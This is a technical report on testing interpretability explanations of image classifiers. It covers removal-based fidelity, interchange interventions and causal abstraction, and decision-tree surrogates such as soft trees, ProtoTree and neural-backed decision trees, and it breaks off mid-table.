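$$\text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[f(x_i \text{ without the evidence})=y_i]\Big)$$

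$$\text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[f(\text{the evidence alone})=y_i]\Big)$$

The symbol 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fid⁺ is the accuracy lost by removing the evidence, so a high value suggests the evidence was necessary. Fid⁻ is the accuracy lost by keeping only the evidence, so a low value suggests it was sufficient. For example, if a model classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly when it sees the full pictures, 30 when the evidence is removed and 85 when only the evidence is kept, Fid⁺ is 0.60 and Fid⁻ is 0.05.

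These formulas compare the model with the correct labels. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against this because an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes. Comparing with the model's original prediction would avoid the problem.

Removal tests can also miss evidence that the model used. If either ear is enough to identify a cat, hiding one ear doesn't change the answer, so a test that hides one region at a time would count both ears as unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. Even a perfect result would show only which evidence the answer depends on, not whether the network used that evidence to choose "animal" before it used anything else to choose "cat".

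### When removing evidence misleads

Blacking out part of a picture can change the network's answer simply because the altered picture is unlike the network's training data. This was also a concern with the xAiTrees tests. Zheng and colleagues found that the plain removal test sometimes scored completely random explanations above ones that matched the true evidence.

An earlier remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), blanks out the evidence in the training pictures and trains a new network on them. Retraining gets the network used to black areas, but their shapes can still reveal the class. If an explanation outlines the cat, for example, blanking out that area leaves a cat-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. ROAR also requires training a new network for every explanation method.

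F-Fidelity avoids retraining on the explanations themselves:

1. Continue training the network on pictures with random parts removed, up to a fixed fraction β of the picture.
2. Remove a random part of the evidence that the explanation names, but never more than β of the whole picture, and record the loss of accuracy.
3. Do the same with the parts of the picture that the explanation leaves out.

The random removals in training do not depend on any explanation, so the shape of the removed area can't reveal the class. The limit β keeps the test images similar to those the network saw in training.

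To check the method, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from two established techniques and replaced between 0 and 100 percent of them with noise. More noise should make an explanation worse, so removing the evidence it names should matter less. On the removal test, the ideal correlation between noise and score is therefore −1:

| Pictures and explanation method | Plain removal | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
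|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked the explanations almost backwards, and F-Fidelity was better but far from perfect. Tests that kept the evidence and removed the rest gave the right order in all four rows, whichever method Zheng and colleagues used. These tests did much worse on sensor readings from a boiler, where the plain version reached a correlation of only 0.22 and F-Fidelity reached 0.86, compared with an ideal of 1.

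The additional training has a cost, though. It produces a slightly different network, so a good score is only indirect evidence about the original.

### Copying an internal state from one picture to another

Researchers have to change the network's internal states rather than its input to find out whether one of those states works like the "animal" node. The strictest tests of this kind are based on causal abstraction. In this theory, a network implements an algorithm if its states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this idea in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* to define what it takes for any system, including a brain, to carry out a computation. Lorenz and Tull (2026) write in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that a match with an understandable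 causal model can provide a "gold standard" of interpretability.

The usual test is an interchange intervention, which gives an internal state the value it would have had for a different input:

1. Run the network on a picture of a car and record the state that supposedly holds "animal or vehicle".
2. Run the network on the cat photograph, and overwrite that state with the recorded one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and note the answer.
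4. Make the corresponding change in the tree and compare the two answers.

In the four-class network, f₁ and f₃ are a natural candidate for this state because Tree A's root uses only them. Suppose the car picture has features 0, 1 and 1.5. Copying its f₁ and f₃ into the run on the cat changes the features from 2, 1, 0 to 0, 1, 1.5. The logits become 1 for cat, 0.5 for dog, 4 for car and 3.5 for truck, so the network predicts "car". Tree A also predicts "car", because its root now outputs "vehicle" and the next node uses the cat photograph's own f₂, which is positive.

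This result is still ambiguous, because the copied state might have carried the whole answer "car" rather than just "vehicle". Repeating the test with a truck picture, with features 0, −1 and 1.5, separates these possibilities. Tree A still predicts "car", since f₂ still comes from the cat. In a real network, the pair of tests might come out in several ways:

| Answer after copying from the car | Answer after copying from the truck | What it would show |
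|---|---|---|
| car | car | The state carries the group, and later steps use it as Tree A predicts |
| car | truck | The state carries the whole class, so it is not a separate coarse step |
| cat | cat | Later steps don't depend on this state, or the same information also reaches them another way |
| dog | dog | The state affects the answer, but not as a choice between animals and vehicles |

The four-class network outputs "car" both times. Tree A can predict a specific vehicle only because its vehicle node has a test that works on any picture. A bare class hierarchy would predict only some vehicle, because it does not specify which vehicle class should replace "cat".

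Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of pictures and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the change. In trained networks, a state is often spread over many units that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search handles this by learning a rotation of the units' values and copying only some of the rotated coordinates.

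Geiger and colleagues applied this method to a network that had learned to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. No set of units behaved like the intermediate result "the first pair matches", but they found a state that did after rotating the activations. A trained network can therefore contain a real intermediate step that is not visible in its individual units.

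Copying states, like removing pixels, can take a network outside its normal conditions. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a class whose natural states fill a circle of radius r. Combining the horizontal position of the circle's rightmost point with the vertical position of its topmost point gives a state outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. They found such shifts in three popular intervention methods, including a version of distributed alignment search. A shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can activate pathways that ordinary inputs never use, and the network may then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the shifts by adding a penalty for unnatural states when training the mapping. The problem doesn't arise in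 the four-class example, because the mixed features are exactly those of the car picture.

### The objection that any network can match any tree

A perfect score on interchange interventions can be meaningless if the mapping is too flexible, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved. In outline, their argument runs:

1. A network implements an algorithm if some reversible mapping makes their responses to interventions match.
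2. The definition sets no limit on how complex the mapping may be.
3. If every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, a complex enough mapping can recover the input and take account of what any given algorithm would do with it.
4. If every layer can also lead to any possible output, the mapping can always choose a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires.
5. So a perfect mapping exists between almost any network and almost any algorithm for the same task.

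The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable (as digital pictures are), that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and that it performs the task correctly. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions in steps 3 and 4 can fail in some settings, but their experiments suggest that the problem also arises in practice. In these experiments, language models had to complete sentences with the name of the person receiving something. With complex mappings, the researchers reached 100 percent interchange accuracy even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, so the score evidently reflects the mapping rather than the model.

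One reply is to restrict the mapping, which blocks the argument at step 2. In the same experiments, rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly tracked how well the model could do the task. Allowing only linear mappings makes sense if networks store information linearly, as much of the field assumes. But Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that clearly do not, so a linear search could miss a real coarse step.

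A search for an animal/vehicle state could also find a false one. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a linear mapping, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, under which a language model appeared to choose singular or plural verbs according to the subject's gender, so that "the man" took "is" and "the woman" took "are". No competent model of English does this. The mapping had combined two unrelated directions in the model's internal states, one that separates the sentences by gender and one that pushes the verb towards singular or plural. The animal/vehicle search could go wrong in the same way, by combining a direction that only tracks the difference between animals and vehicles with another that changes the model's answer.

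*Parasite Features* gives a less obvious case, from two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The candidate state was whether the ones digits produce a carry. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and interventions of this kind worked well. But deleting the supposed carry state lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. This is strong evidence that the model did not normally rely on that state, though not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. Anyone who finds an "animal" state by copying should also delete it and check whether the network can still tell animals from vehicles.

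Geiger and colleagues answer the original objection differently. They accept that under an unrestricted mapping almost every network implements almost every algorithm, and they keep this as a minimal definition of implementation. But they think a good explanation must also predict what the system will do with new inputs, which a contrived mapping is unlikely to do. The language-model experiments support this view, since the learned mapping failed when the test sentences contained names absent from its training. A comparable check for image classifiers would be to fit the mapping on cats, dogs, cars and trucks and then test it on horses and buses.

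### When several trees pass the same test

The four-class network also passes the interchange test for Tree B. If we copy f₂ from the truck picture into the run on the cat, the features become 2, −1 and 0, and the largest logit is 1.5, for dog. Tree B also predicts dog, because its root now selects "dog or truck" and the next node selects dog. The mapping is already as simple as possible, so restricting mappings further wouldn't help. These tests show that the network has separate states for the two distinctions, but not that it settles either of them first.

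Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how common such ties are. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to check every part of it:

- 85 different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each in terms of logic gates.
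- Only two candidate algorithms, tested by interchange interventions, had 159 perfect mappings onto the network between them.

The problem was worse in larger networks. The median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

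The objection to level-by-level explanations is that a test can't show one to be right if incompatible explanations also pass it perfectly. How serious this is depends on what counts as incompatible. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two different places as two rival explanations. Someone who only wants to know whether a network separates animals from vehicles can ignore that difference, but not the one between Tree A and Tree B.

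Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. A pragmatist may not need a unique explanation, as long as the chosen one predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That would satisfy a developer who wants to change the network's output from "animal" to "vehicle", but not one who wants to know the order in which the network made its choices. Choosing the simplest explanation is unlikely to resolve the problem, because one extra unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different explanation. A stricter test could require an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to justify leaving any part out. Lorenz and Tull propose another stricter test, in which each step of the algorithm must match a part of the network, in addition to the algorithm matching the network's overall response to interventions.

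### Accounts that hold for some inputs

Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation simpler than the model will be faithful everywhere, because simplifying loses information. They would rather researchers measure how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks or inputs. For example, a tree might describe a network well for ordinary photographs of pets but badly for drawings of them.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) applied a version of this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Interchange tests showed that the first four layers stored the three numbers separately and that only the total remained by layer 11. For the layers in between, the hypothesis that the model adds the first two numbers first was more accurate than hypotheses with other orders,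 but it was still only partly accurate. A score of, say, 70 percent is hard to interpret because the hypothesis could be mostly right or completely misleading.

One method lets different algorithms explain different inputs. It assigns each algorithm the largest set of inputs it can find on which that algorithm reaches a chosen interchange accuracy. The remaining inputs go to a trivial account, which makes no claim about intermediate steps. The strength of the explanation is the share of inputs with a non-trivial account. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, no single algorithm explained more than half of the inputs at 100 percent accuracy, while one combination of two explained 75 percent and another 88 percent. At 80 percent accuracy, every algorithm covered all the inputs by itself, so they all looked equally strong.

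For an image classifier, the result might be that Tree A passes 95 percent of interchange tests on 60 percent of pictures, and that the order of steps on the rest is unknown. This is more useful than a single average because a person can find out whether the tree explains a given picture. But the method picks the inputs on which each account does well. Pîslar and colleagues could test every possible input to their small tasks, which is impossible with photographs. A developer would therefore also need a rule for assigning new pictures to accounts, and would have to test that rule on pictures not used to choose it.

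## A path through a decision tree as an explanation

Finding intermediate steps inside an ordinary network takes elaborate tests. A decision tree seems to avoid the problem, because its steps are already in plain view. The argument for offering a path as an explanation runs:

1. The tree makes the prediction.
2. The prediction depends only on the tests along one path.
3. A person can understand what each test checks.
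4. The prediction depends on every one of those tests.

If all four statements are true, the path is the reason for the prediction. They can all be true for a small tree with simple tests, but each can be false when a tree imitates a network or uses a network's features.

### Soft decision trees

The tree that Frosst and Hinton trained to imitate a network works directly on pixels. Each inner node i has a filter, which is a list of weights wᵢ with one weight per pixel, and a constant bᵢ. The node sends a picture x to the right with probability:

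$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(x\cdot w_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and a larger β moves that probability closer to 0 or 1. If the weighted sum of pixels plus the constant is 2, the picture goes right with probability 0.88 when β is 1 and 0.998 when β is 3. As in HPnet, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the path probability of its leaf.

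Each leaf ℓ stores a fixed probability Q for every class k, which training sets and which is the same for every picture. Training adjusts the filters and the leaves together to reduce this loss:

$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^{\ell}(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^{\ell}_k$$

Here P is the path probability and T is the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others if the tree learns from labels alone. The loss is large when a picture is likely to reach a leaf that gives its class a low probability. (The paper prints a further logarithm around the whole sum, but the sum is negative and has no logarithm. The version here follows the description in words.)

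Without a further term, training tended to get stuck, with some nodes sending almost every picture the same way. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for unbalanced nodes:

$$C = -\lambda \sum_i \big(0.5\log \alpha_i + 0.5 \log(1-\alpha_i)\big)$$

Here αᵢ is the average share of its pictures that node i sends right, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An even split adds 0.69 to the sum, while a 90/10 split adds 1.20. Accuracy improved when the penalty halved with each level down the tree, because a node near the bottom may handle only two classes, in unequal numbers.

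To pass on what the network had learned, they used targets that combined the true labels with the network's own probabilities. If a handwritten 3 looks a little like an 8, the network's output includes that information and the label doesn't. They tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on two datasets without pictures:

| Accuracy | Tree, labels only | Tree, with network's outputs | Network |
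|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcomes of Connect4 games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Capital letters, from numerical measurements | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

### What the path says about the original network

The path explains the tree's predictions, but it is much weaker evidence about the network. Given their accuracies, the two models must disagree on at least 2.45 percent of the MNIST test pictures and at least 14.9 percent of the letters. On those inputs, the path leads to an answer that the network didn't give.

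A tree may give the same answer as the network for a different reason. One node near the bottom of an MNIST tree separates 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to ink in the two places that would close a 3 into an 8. This sensible, readable test reveals a regularity in the digits that the network may also use, but the network could instead rely on something else, such as the shape of the strokes on the right. In the Connect4 tree, the first filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre. Frosst and Hinton present this as a finding about the game, which is a safer conclusion than one about the network.

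One way to narrow the gap is to have the tree imitate only part of the network. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, keep a trained network's convolutional layers, which produce its features, and replace the later layers with a decision tree. They train the tree on the inputs and outputs of the layers it replaces. Each node tests a weighted sum of a few features. The trees are small, often with one leaf per class, and match the network's predictions closely.

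Because the tree and the original network share their features, a path can identify features worth testing in the network itself. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán used what they learned from the tree to edit an image the network had misclassified, and the network then classified it correctly. This is evidence that the features matter to the network, but not that the layers the tree replaced computed the same decisions in the same order.

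### Hard and soft routing

Even when the tree itself makes the prediction, the answer may not come from a single path. Consider a small soft tree with these four leaves, each certain of its class:

| Leaf | First branch | Second branch | Path probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left, 0.48 | left, 0.70 | 0.34 | cat |
| 2 | left, 0.48 | right, 0.30 | 0.14 | dog |
| 3 | right, 0.52 | left, 0.52 | 0.27 | car |
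| 4 | right, 0.52 | right, 0.48 | 0.25 | dog |

Averaging the leaves, weighted by path probability, gives "dog" with probability 0.39. Choosing the most probable leaf gives "cat". The greedy rule, which takes the more probable branch at each node, gives "car". If the tree averages its leaves, no single path explains "dog", because that answer comes from two leaves on opposite sides of the root.

Frosst and Hinton found that averaging was only marginally more accurate than using the most probable leaf. They chose the single leaf because its explanation needs only the filters on one path, which in a tree of depth 8 is 8 filters instead of 255. But finding the most probable leaf involves comparing it with the others, so a change to a node off the path could make a different leaf the most probable. The path alone shows that its leaf is the most probable only if its probability is above 0.5, since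 the probabilities of all the leaves add up to 1. Under the greedy rule, nodes off the path have no effect.

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán regard soft trees as black boxes because every input follows every path. They warn that turning a soft tree into a hard one after training lowers its accuracy considerably, and recommend training a hard tree from the start. Hard trees are difficult to train because a tiny change to a node's weights usually leaves its choice of branch unchanged, and so doesn't show how to improve the weights.

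DecisioNet, a network that Gottlieb and Werman (2022), in *DecisioNet*, built in the shape of a tree, gets around this by mixing the two kinds of routing during training. At random, each node either makes a hard choice or blends its two branches, and the weights always adjust as if it had blended them. After training, all choices are hard. The method converts an existing network as follows:

1. Measure how often the network confuses each pair of classes, and group the classes it confuses most. On CIFAR-10, the first split separated animals from vehicles, and the next separated cars and trucks from planes and ships.
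2. Choose points at which to split the network's layers into two branches, each with half the filters.
3. Add a small routing module at each split, and train it to send each class to its group's branch while the whole network learns to classify.

Only one branch after each split affects the answer, so the design also saves computation. On CIFAR-10, a version with two splits needed 42 percent fewer arithmetic operations, and its accuracy fell only from 87.0 to 86.8 percent. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, a similar version needed 56 percent fewer operations, but accuracy fell from 80.7 to 75.7 percent. Gottlieb and Werman calculated these savings by counting only the operations on the chosen path. They note that common software doesn't support such trees when it processes pictures in batches, so in practice they ran every branch and set the unused ones to zero.

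The path in DecisioNet is the route the picture actually took, but the branch names can mislead. Gottlieb and Werman let every leaf predict every class, so a cat sent down the vehicle branch can still be classified as "cat". The name "vehicle" describes only the classes that the routing module learned to send there. Gottlieb and Werman also observed that the network sometimes stopped following the routing labels during training while its classification accuracy kept improving. Only forcing the root's choice of branch would show whether the path can be read as "animal, then cat".

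### A tree that looks for parts of a picture

A path through a decision tree is more useful as an explanation if the reader can see the reason for each branch taken. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) presents ProtoTree, which places one prototype at each inner node. The tree has no predefined class hierarchy (unlike HPnet) and learns its splits from class labels alone. It might classify a bird as a scarlet tanager because the bird has a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye.

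For bird pictures, the backbone outputs a grid of 7 by 7 patches with 256 numbers each. A node finds the patch z closest to its prototype p and sends the picture to the right with probability:

$$p_{\text{right}} = e^{-\lVert z - p\rVert}$$

A distance of 0 gives a probability of 1, a distance of 0.69 gives 0.5, and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. Going right therefore means the prototype is present and going left means it is absent, so absence can also count as evidence. During training the routing is soft, and all leaves contribute to the prediction.

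Nauta and colleagues then simplify the tree. For the standard set of 200 bird species, they started with 511 prototypes and removed the parts of the tree whose leaves gave nearly equal probability to every species, which left about 202. Next, they replaced each prototype with the closest training patch, as in HPnet but only once, after training. Accuracy stayed at 82.2 percent throughout. Finally, they compared soft routing with two ways of using a single path:

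| Rule | Accuracy | Same answer as soft routing |
|---|---|---|
| Average all leaves | 82.20% | |
| Most probable leaf | 82.19% | 99.9% |
| Greedy | 82.07% | 98.7% |

Hard routing lost almost no accuracy here, despite the general warning from Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán. One likely reason is that most leaves had learned either a single species or almost nothing, and pruning removed the uninformative ones. A greedy path contains about eight prototypes on average and at most nine. Greedy routing uses no other nodes, so when a program classifies this way, the path is faithful to its routing.

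The larger loss of accuracy comes from using a prototype tree instead of a conventional network. Conventional networks reached up to 87.5 percent on the same birds. On a set of 196 types of car, they reached up to 93.8 percent, while ProtoTree reached 86.6 percent. Averaging five ProtoTrees raised accuracy to 87.2 percent on birds and 91.5 percent on cars, but each explanation then covers five paths, with up to 45 prototypes for a bird.

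Some of the prototypes in these trees seem to show background. One path to "white-breasted nuthatch" includes a patch of sky, and one node separates grey catbirds from black terns by whether a green leaf is present. Nauta and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the tree reveals a bias it learned from its training pictures. They also report that it isn't always clear why the model found a patch similar to a prototype, and that prototypes near the root are sometimes harder to interpret than those near the leaves. This is a drawback for an explanation that should go from coarse to fine, because the path starts at the root.

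### When the displayed patch is not what the node detects

A node in ProtoTree compares lists of numbers from the backbone, while a person reading the explanation compares pictures. The explanation works only if pictures with similar numbers also look similar to that person. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* on ProtoPNet, an earlier prototype network that adds up weighted similarities rather than using a tree.

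In their first experiment, they took a picture of a bird whose head ProtoPNet had matched to a prototype of a bird's head. They then added noise that was too faint for a person to see and computed to move the match elsewhere. ProtoPNet now matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a high similarity score, and still classified the bird correctly.

The second experiment needed no tailored noise. They trained ProtoPNet on a dataset in which the pictures of half the species had been heavily JPEG-compressed, as might happen when a dataset combines several sources. When they tested it on uncompressed pictures of those species, similarity scores fell sharply, although the pictures looked much the same to a person. The network had evidently learned to use traces of the compression. The displayed patches showed parts of birds and did not reveal this.

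Hoffmann and colleagues call their results a reason for caution but don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general. They consider the first experiment unsurprising, since carefully computed noise can mislead most networks. They also found that training on altered pictures made the matches more robust, though it also reduced accuracy somewhat. The compression result is more worrying for everyday use, because a developer might not know that the sources differ.

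ProtoTree could fail in a similar way, since its nodes also compare patches by their distance in the backbone's features. Each node uses only the closest patch, wherever that patch is in the picture. If noise moved a match from the head to the stomach without changing the distance, the picture would take the same path to the same answer. The path would still record the routing correctly, but "the bird has a red head" would be a wrong description of a test that matched the stomach.

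A different fault is in how the program draws the patch. Both ProtoTree and ProtoPNet enlarge the small grid of similarities to the size of the picture and mark the area around the best match. But each position in the grid can depend on much more of the picture than the area beneath it, and sometimes on all of it. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, tested the marked areas by deleting up to 2 percent of a picture, starting with the pixels that a display method ranked highest. If the method has found the pixels that matter, deleting them should change the similarity score a lot.

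Two alternatives, Smoothgrads and PRP, did better than the built-in display. Smoothgrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over noisy copies of the picture, and PRP traces the score back through the network layer by layer. The supplement, *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), reports accuracy of about 83 percent for the tested ProtoTrees on both birds and cars, so poor training is unlikely to explain the difference.

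The better displays also changed the apparent reasons for ProtoTree's decisions. In one example, the built-in patches suggested that it was comparing only tree branches, when it was also using the bird. Xu-Darme and colleagues measured how much of each patch overlapped the bird's outline and found that the built-in display often creates a false impression of bias towards the background. The sky and the green leaf in Nauta and colleagues' examples may therefore be real biases or partly products of the display. An imprecise patch can also hide a real bias, such as a reliance on watermarks.

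Replacing the display is an easy fix because the tree and its predictions stay the same, but it only shows more accurately where the evidence is. A person still can't tell from a precise outline of a red wing whether the node responds to the colour, the shape or the texture of the feathers.

### Paths with tests that don't matter

Suppose that the routing is hard and every test is perfectly clear. The path can still include tests that are irrelevant to the prediction, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) show in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. They study ordinary trees in which each node tests one feature. One of their examples comes from an algorithm designed to produce small, readable trees. It puts tic-tac-toe boards into class 1 or class 0 by checking which squares hold an x:

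| Test | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| A. Is there an x in the centre? | class 1 | go to B |
| B. Is there an x in the top left? | go to C | go to D |
| C. Is there an x in the bottom left? | class 1 | go to E |
| D. Is there an x in the bottom right? | go to F | class 0 |
| E. Is there an x in the top right? | class 1 | class 0 |
| F. Is there an x in the bottom left? | class 1 | go to G |
| G. Is there an x in the top right? | class 1 | class 0 |

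If a board has an x in the bottom right and top right, but none in the centre, top left or bottom left, it goes through A, B, D, F and G and ends in class 1. The path therefore gives five reasons for the answer.

Izza and colleagues define an abductive path explanation as a set of features from the path that is enough to guarantee the prediction, and that stops being enough if we drop any one of them. Let c be the path's prediction, κ(x) the tree's prediction for an input x, and Sᵢ the values that the path allows for feature i. A set of features X guarantees the prediction if:

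$$\text{for every } x:\quad \Big(x_i \in S_i \text{ for all } i \in X\Big) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c$$

To find the explanation for this board, we can look at the three places where the tree gives class 0 and ask what rules each of them out:

- A "no" at D requires the bottom right to have no x. The board's x in the bottom right rules this out.
- A "no" at G requires the top right to have no x. The board's x in the top right rules this out.
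- A "no" at E requires an x in the top left and none in the top right. Either of those squares on this board rules it out.

Any board with an x in both the bottom right and the top right therefore gets class 1, whatever is in the other three squares. The centre comes first on the path, but makes no difference once those two corners are fixed.

With m yes/no features, a path can be up to m times as long as the explanation it contains. Suppose the correct answer is 1 whenever at least one feature is true. A tree checks the features one at a time and can stop at the first "yes". Whatever order it uses, one path consists of m − 1 "no" answers followed by a "yes". The last "yes" alone guarantees the answer, so the other m − 1 checks are unnecessary in the explanation. Izza and colleagues prove that every tree that computes this function correctly has such a path, including the smallest one.

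Redundancy is also common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two established programs. On average, 32.1 percent of paths in one program's trees and 46.9 percent in the other's had at least one redundant feature. In published trees from algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree, the share ranged from 55 to 75 percent. In one very deep tree, a path of 40 tests could be reduced to conditions on five or six features, though part of that reduction probably comes from testing the same feature repeatedly.

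A simple, fast algorithm removes unnecessary features from a path's explanation. It takes each feature on the path in turn, lets it have any value, and searches the tree for a route to a different prediction. It puts the feature back into the explanation only if it finds such a route. The running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. Cleaning up every path in a tree took 0.06 seconds on average with one program's trees and 0.29 seconds with the other's. Some paths have several valid explanations, so the result can depend on the order in which the algorithm takes the features. Finding the explanation with the fewest features is much harder.

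The full path accurately records what the tree checked, starting with the centre square, while the shorter explanation gives conditions that guarantee the answer. A doctor who reads the full path as a list of reasons could spend time on a symptom that had no bearing on the diagnosis.

### Redundant tests when a network supplies the features

The algorithm also works on a ProtoTree with greedy routing, if we treat "this prototype is present" as a yes/no feature. Each prototype belongs to one node, so a test is redundant only if every leaf on the branch not taken predicts the same class as the path. This should be rare in the bird tree, because 202 prototypes give 203 leaves for 200 species, so few species can have more than one leaf. If every class has exactly one leaf, an ordinary tree with one feature per node has no redundant features, because leaving the path always leads to a different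 class. Trees that follow a class hierarchy usually have this form.

But the algorithm considers every combination of answers, even those that no photograph produces. Suppose that no bird with a red chest and a black wing has a black stripe near its eye. The test for the stripe would then be unnecessary for every real picture of a scarlet tanager, but the algorithm would still keep it if the other branch led to another species. Its explanations still guarantee the answer, but they may be longer than necessary.

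Explanations are harder to shorten with soft routing, because there is no single path and every node can shift some probability between classes. Izza and colleagues' results don't cover trees like those of Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, which test weighted sums of several features. One feature can appear in many of these tests, so letting it vary may change several answers at once. The same problem arises when explaining a ProtoTree's classification by pixels rather than prototypes, because each test can depend on a large part of the picture. Finding which pixels guarantee "scarlet tanager" therefore requires reasoning about the whole backbone, which a fast search through the tree can't do.

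## Decision trees built from a trained network's class weights

Unlike the trees in the last section, which all had to learn their own tests, Wan and colleagues' neural-backed decision tree (NBDT) takes its tests from a trained network. It keeps the network's backbone and reorganises the last layer, which has one list of weights for each class. In *Making decision trees accurate again*, an article for a wider readership, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) call the result "as interpretable as decision trees". Whether that is right depends on what the inner nodes calculate.

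### Turning the last layer into a tree

The method treats each class's list of weights as a point that represents the class, and classes with similar weights as related. It works as follows:

1. Take the weights of every class from the trained last layer and scale the lists to the same length, so that only their direction matters.
2. Merge the two most similar classes into a group. Keep merging the most similar classes or groups until one group contains everything. The order of the merges gives the tree.
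3. Give each inner node the average of the weights of all the classes below it.
4. For a new picture, score each child of a node by multiplying the picture's features by the child's weights and adding up, just as the last layer does for classes. Softmax turns the scores of the children into probabilities.
5. Multiply the probabilities along each path to get the probability of the class at its end.

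If L(i) is the set of classes below node i, w the class weights, x the features and C(i) the children of node i, steps 3 to 5 are:

$$n_i = \frac{1}{|L(i)|}\sum_{k \in L(i)} w_k, \qquad p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\,n_j \cdot x}}{\sum_{c \in C(i)} e^{\,n_c \cdot x}}, \qquad p(k) = \prod_{i \text{ on the path to } k} p(\text{next node} \mid i)$$

The four-class network from the start of this report is small enough to convert by hand. Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two classes' weight vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. It is 0.98 for car and truck, 0.95 for cat and dog, and at most 0.15 for any animal and any vehicle. Clustering therefore pairs the vehicles first, then the animals, and joins the two groups at the root. The averaged weights are (1, 0.75, 0) for animals and (−0.5, 0.75, 2) for vehicles, so "animal" scores higher exactly when 1.5f₁ > 2f₃.

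That is the root test of Tree A. Tree B, which first separates cats and cars from dogs and trucks, described the same network equally well. Clustering rules it out only because cats and cars have dissimilar weights. Similar weights are a reason to draw the tree one way, but they aren't evidence that the network makes the choices in that order.

Clustering produces a tree even when the class weights have little group structure. Long training tends to spread classes apart, which is called neural collapse. In the extreme case, as *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) defines it, the weights of every pair of classes form the same angle. All classes would then be equally close to each other, so the merges would be arbitrary. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) measured how well the distances between ImageNet classes in a network's features match their distances in WordNet. For the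 top layers, the correlation peaked at about 0.6 midway through training and then declined.

Clustering the weights earlier, as this suggests doing, gave a less accurate tree when Wan and colleagues tried it. Their best tree from a partly trained network reached 76.04 percent on CIFAR-100, against 77.09 percent for a tree from fully trained weights. Fully trained weights evidently keep enough structure for the tree to classify well. *HCL-FF* (2026) still uses the procedure to build its class hierarchies, to avoid specifying the groups by hand.

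### When the tree and the last layer disagree

For the cat photograph in the introduction, the converted tree gives the same probabilities as the ordinary last layer, 0.95 for animal and 0.59 for cat. They match because, in that network, cat always beats dog by the same margin as car beats truck. Real networks aren't so tidy. Suppose another network gives a picture of a cat these logits:

| | cat | dog | car | truck |
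|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Ordinary last layer | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Tree: probability of the group | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
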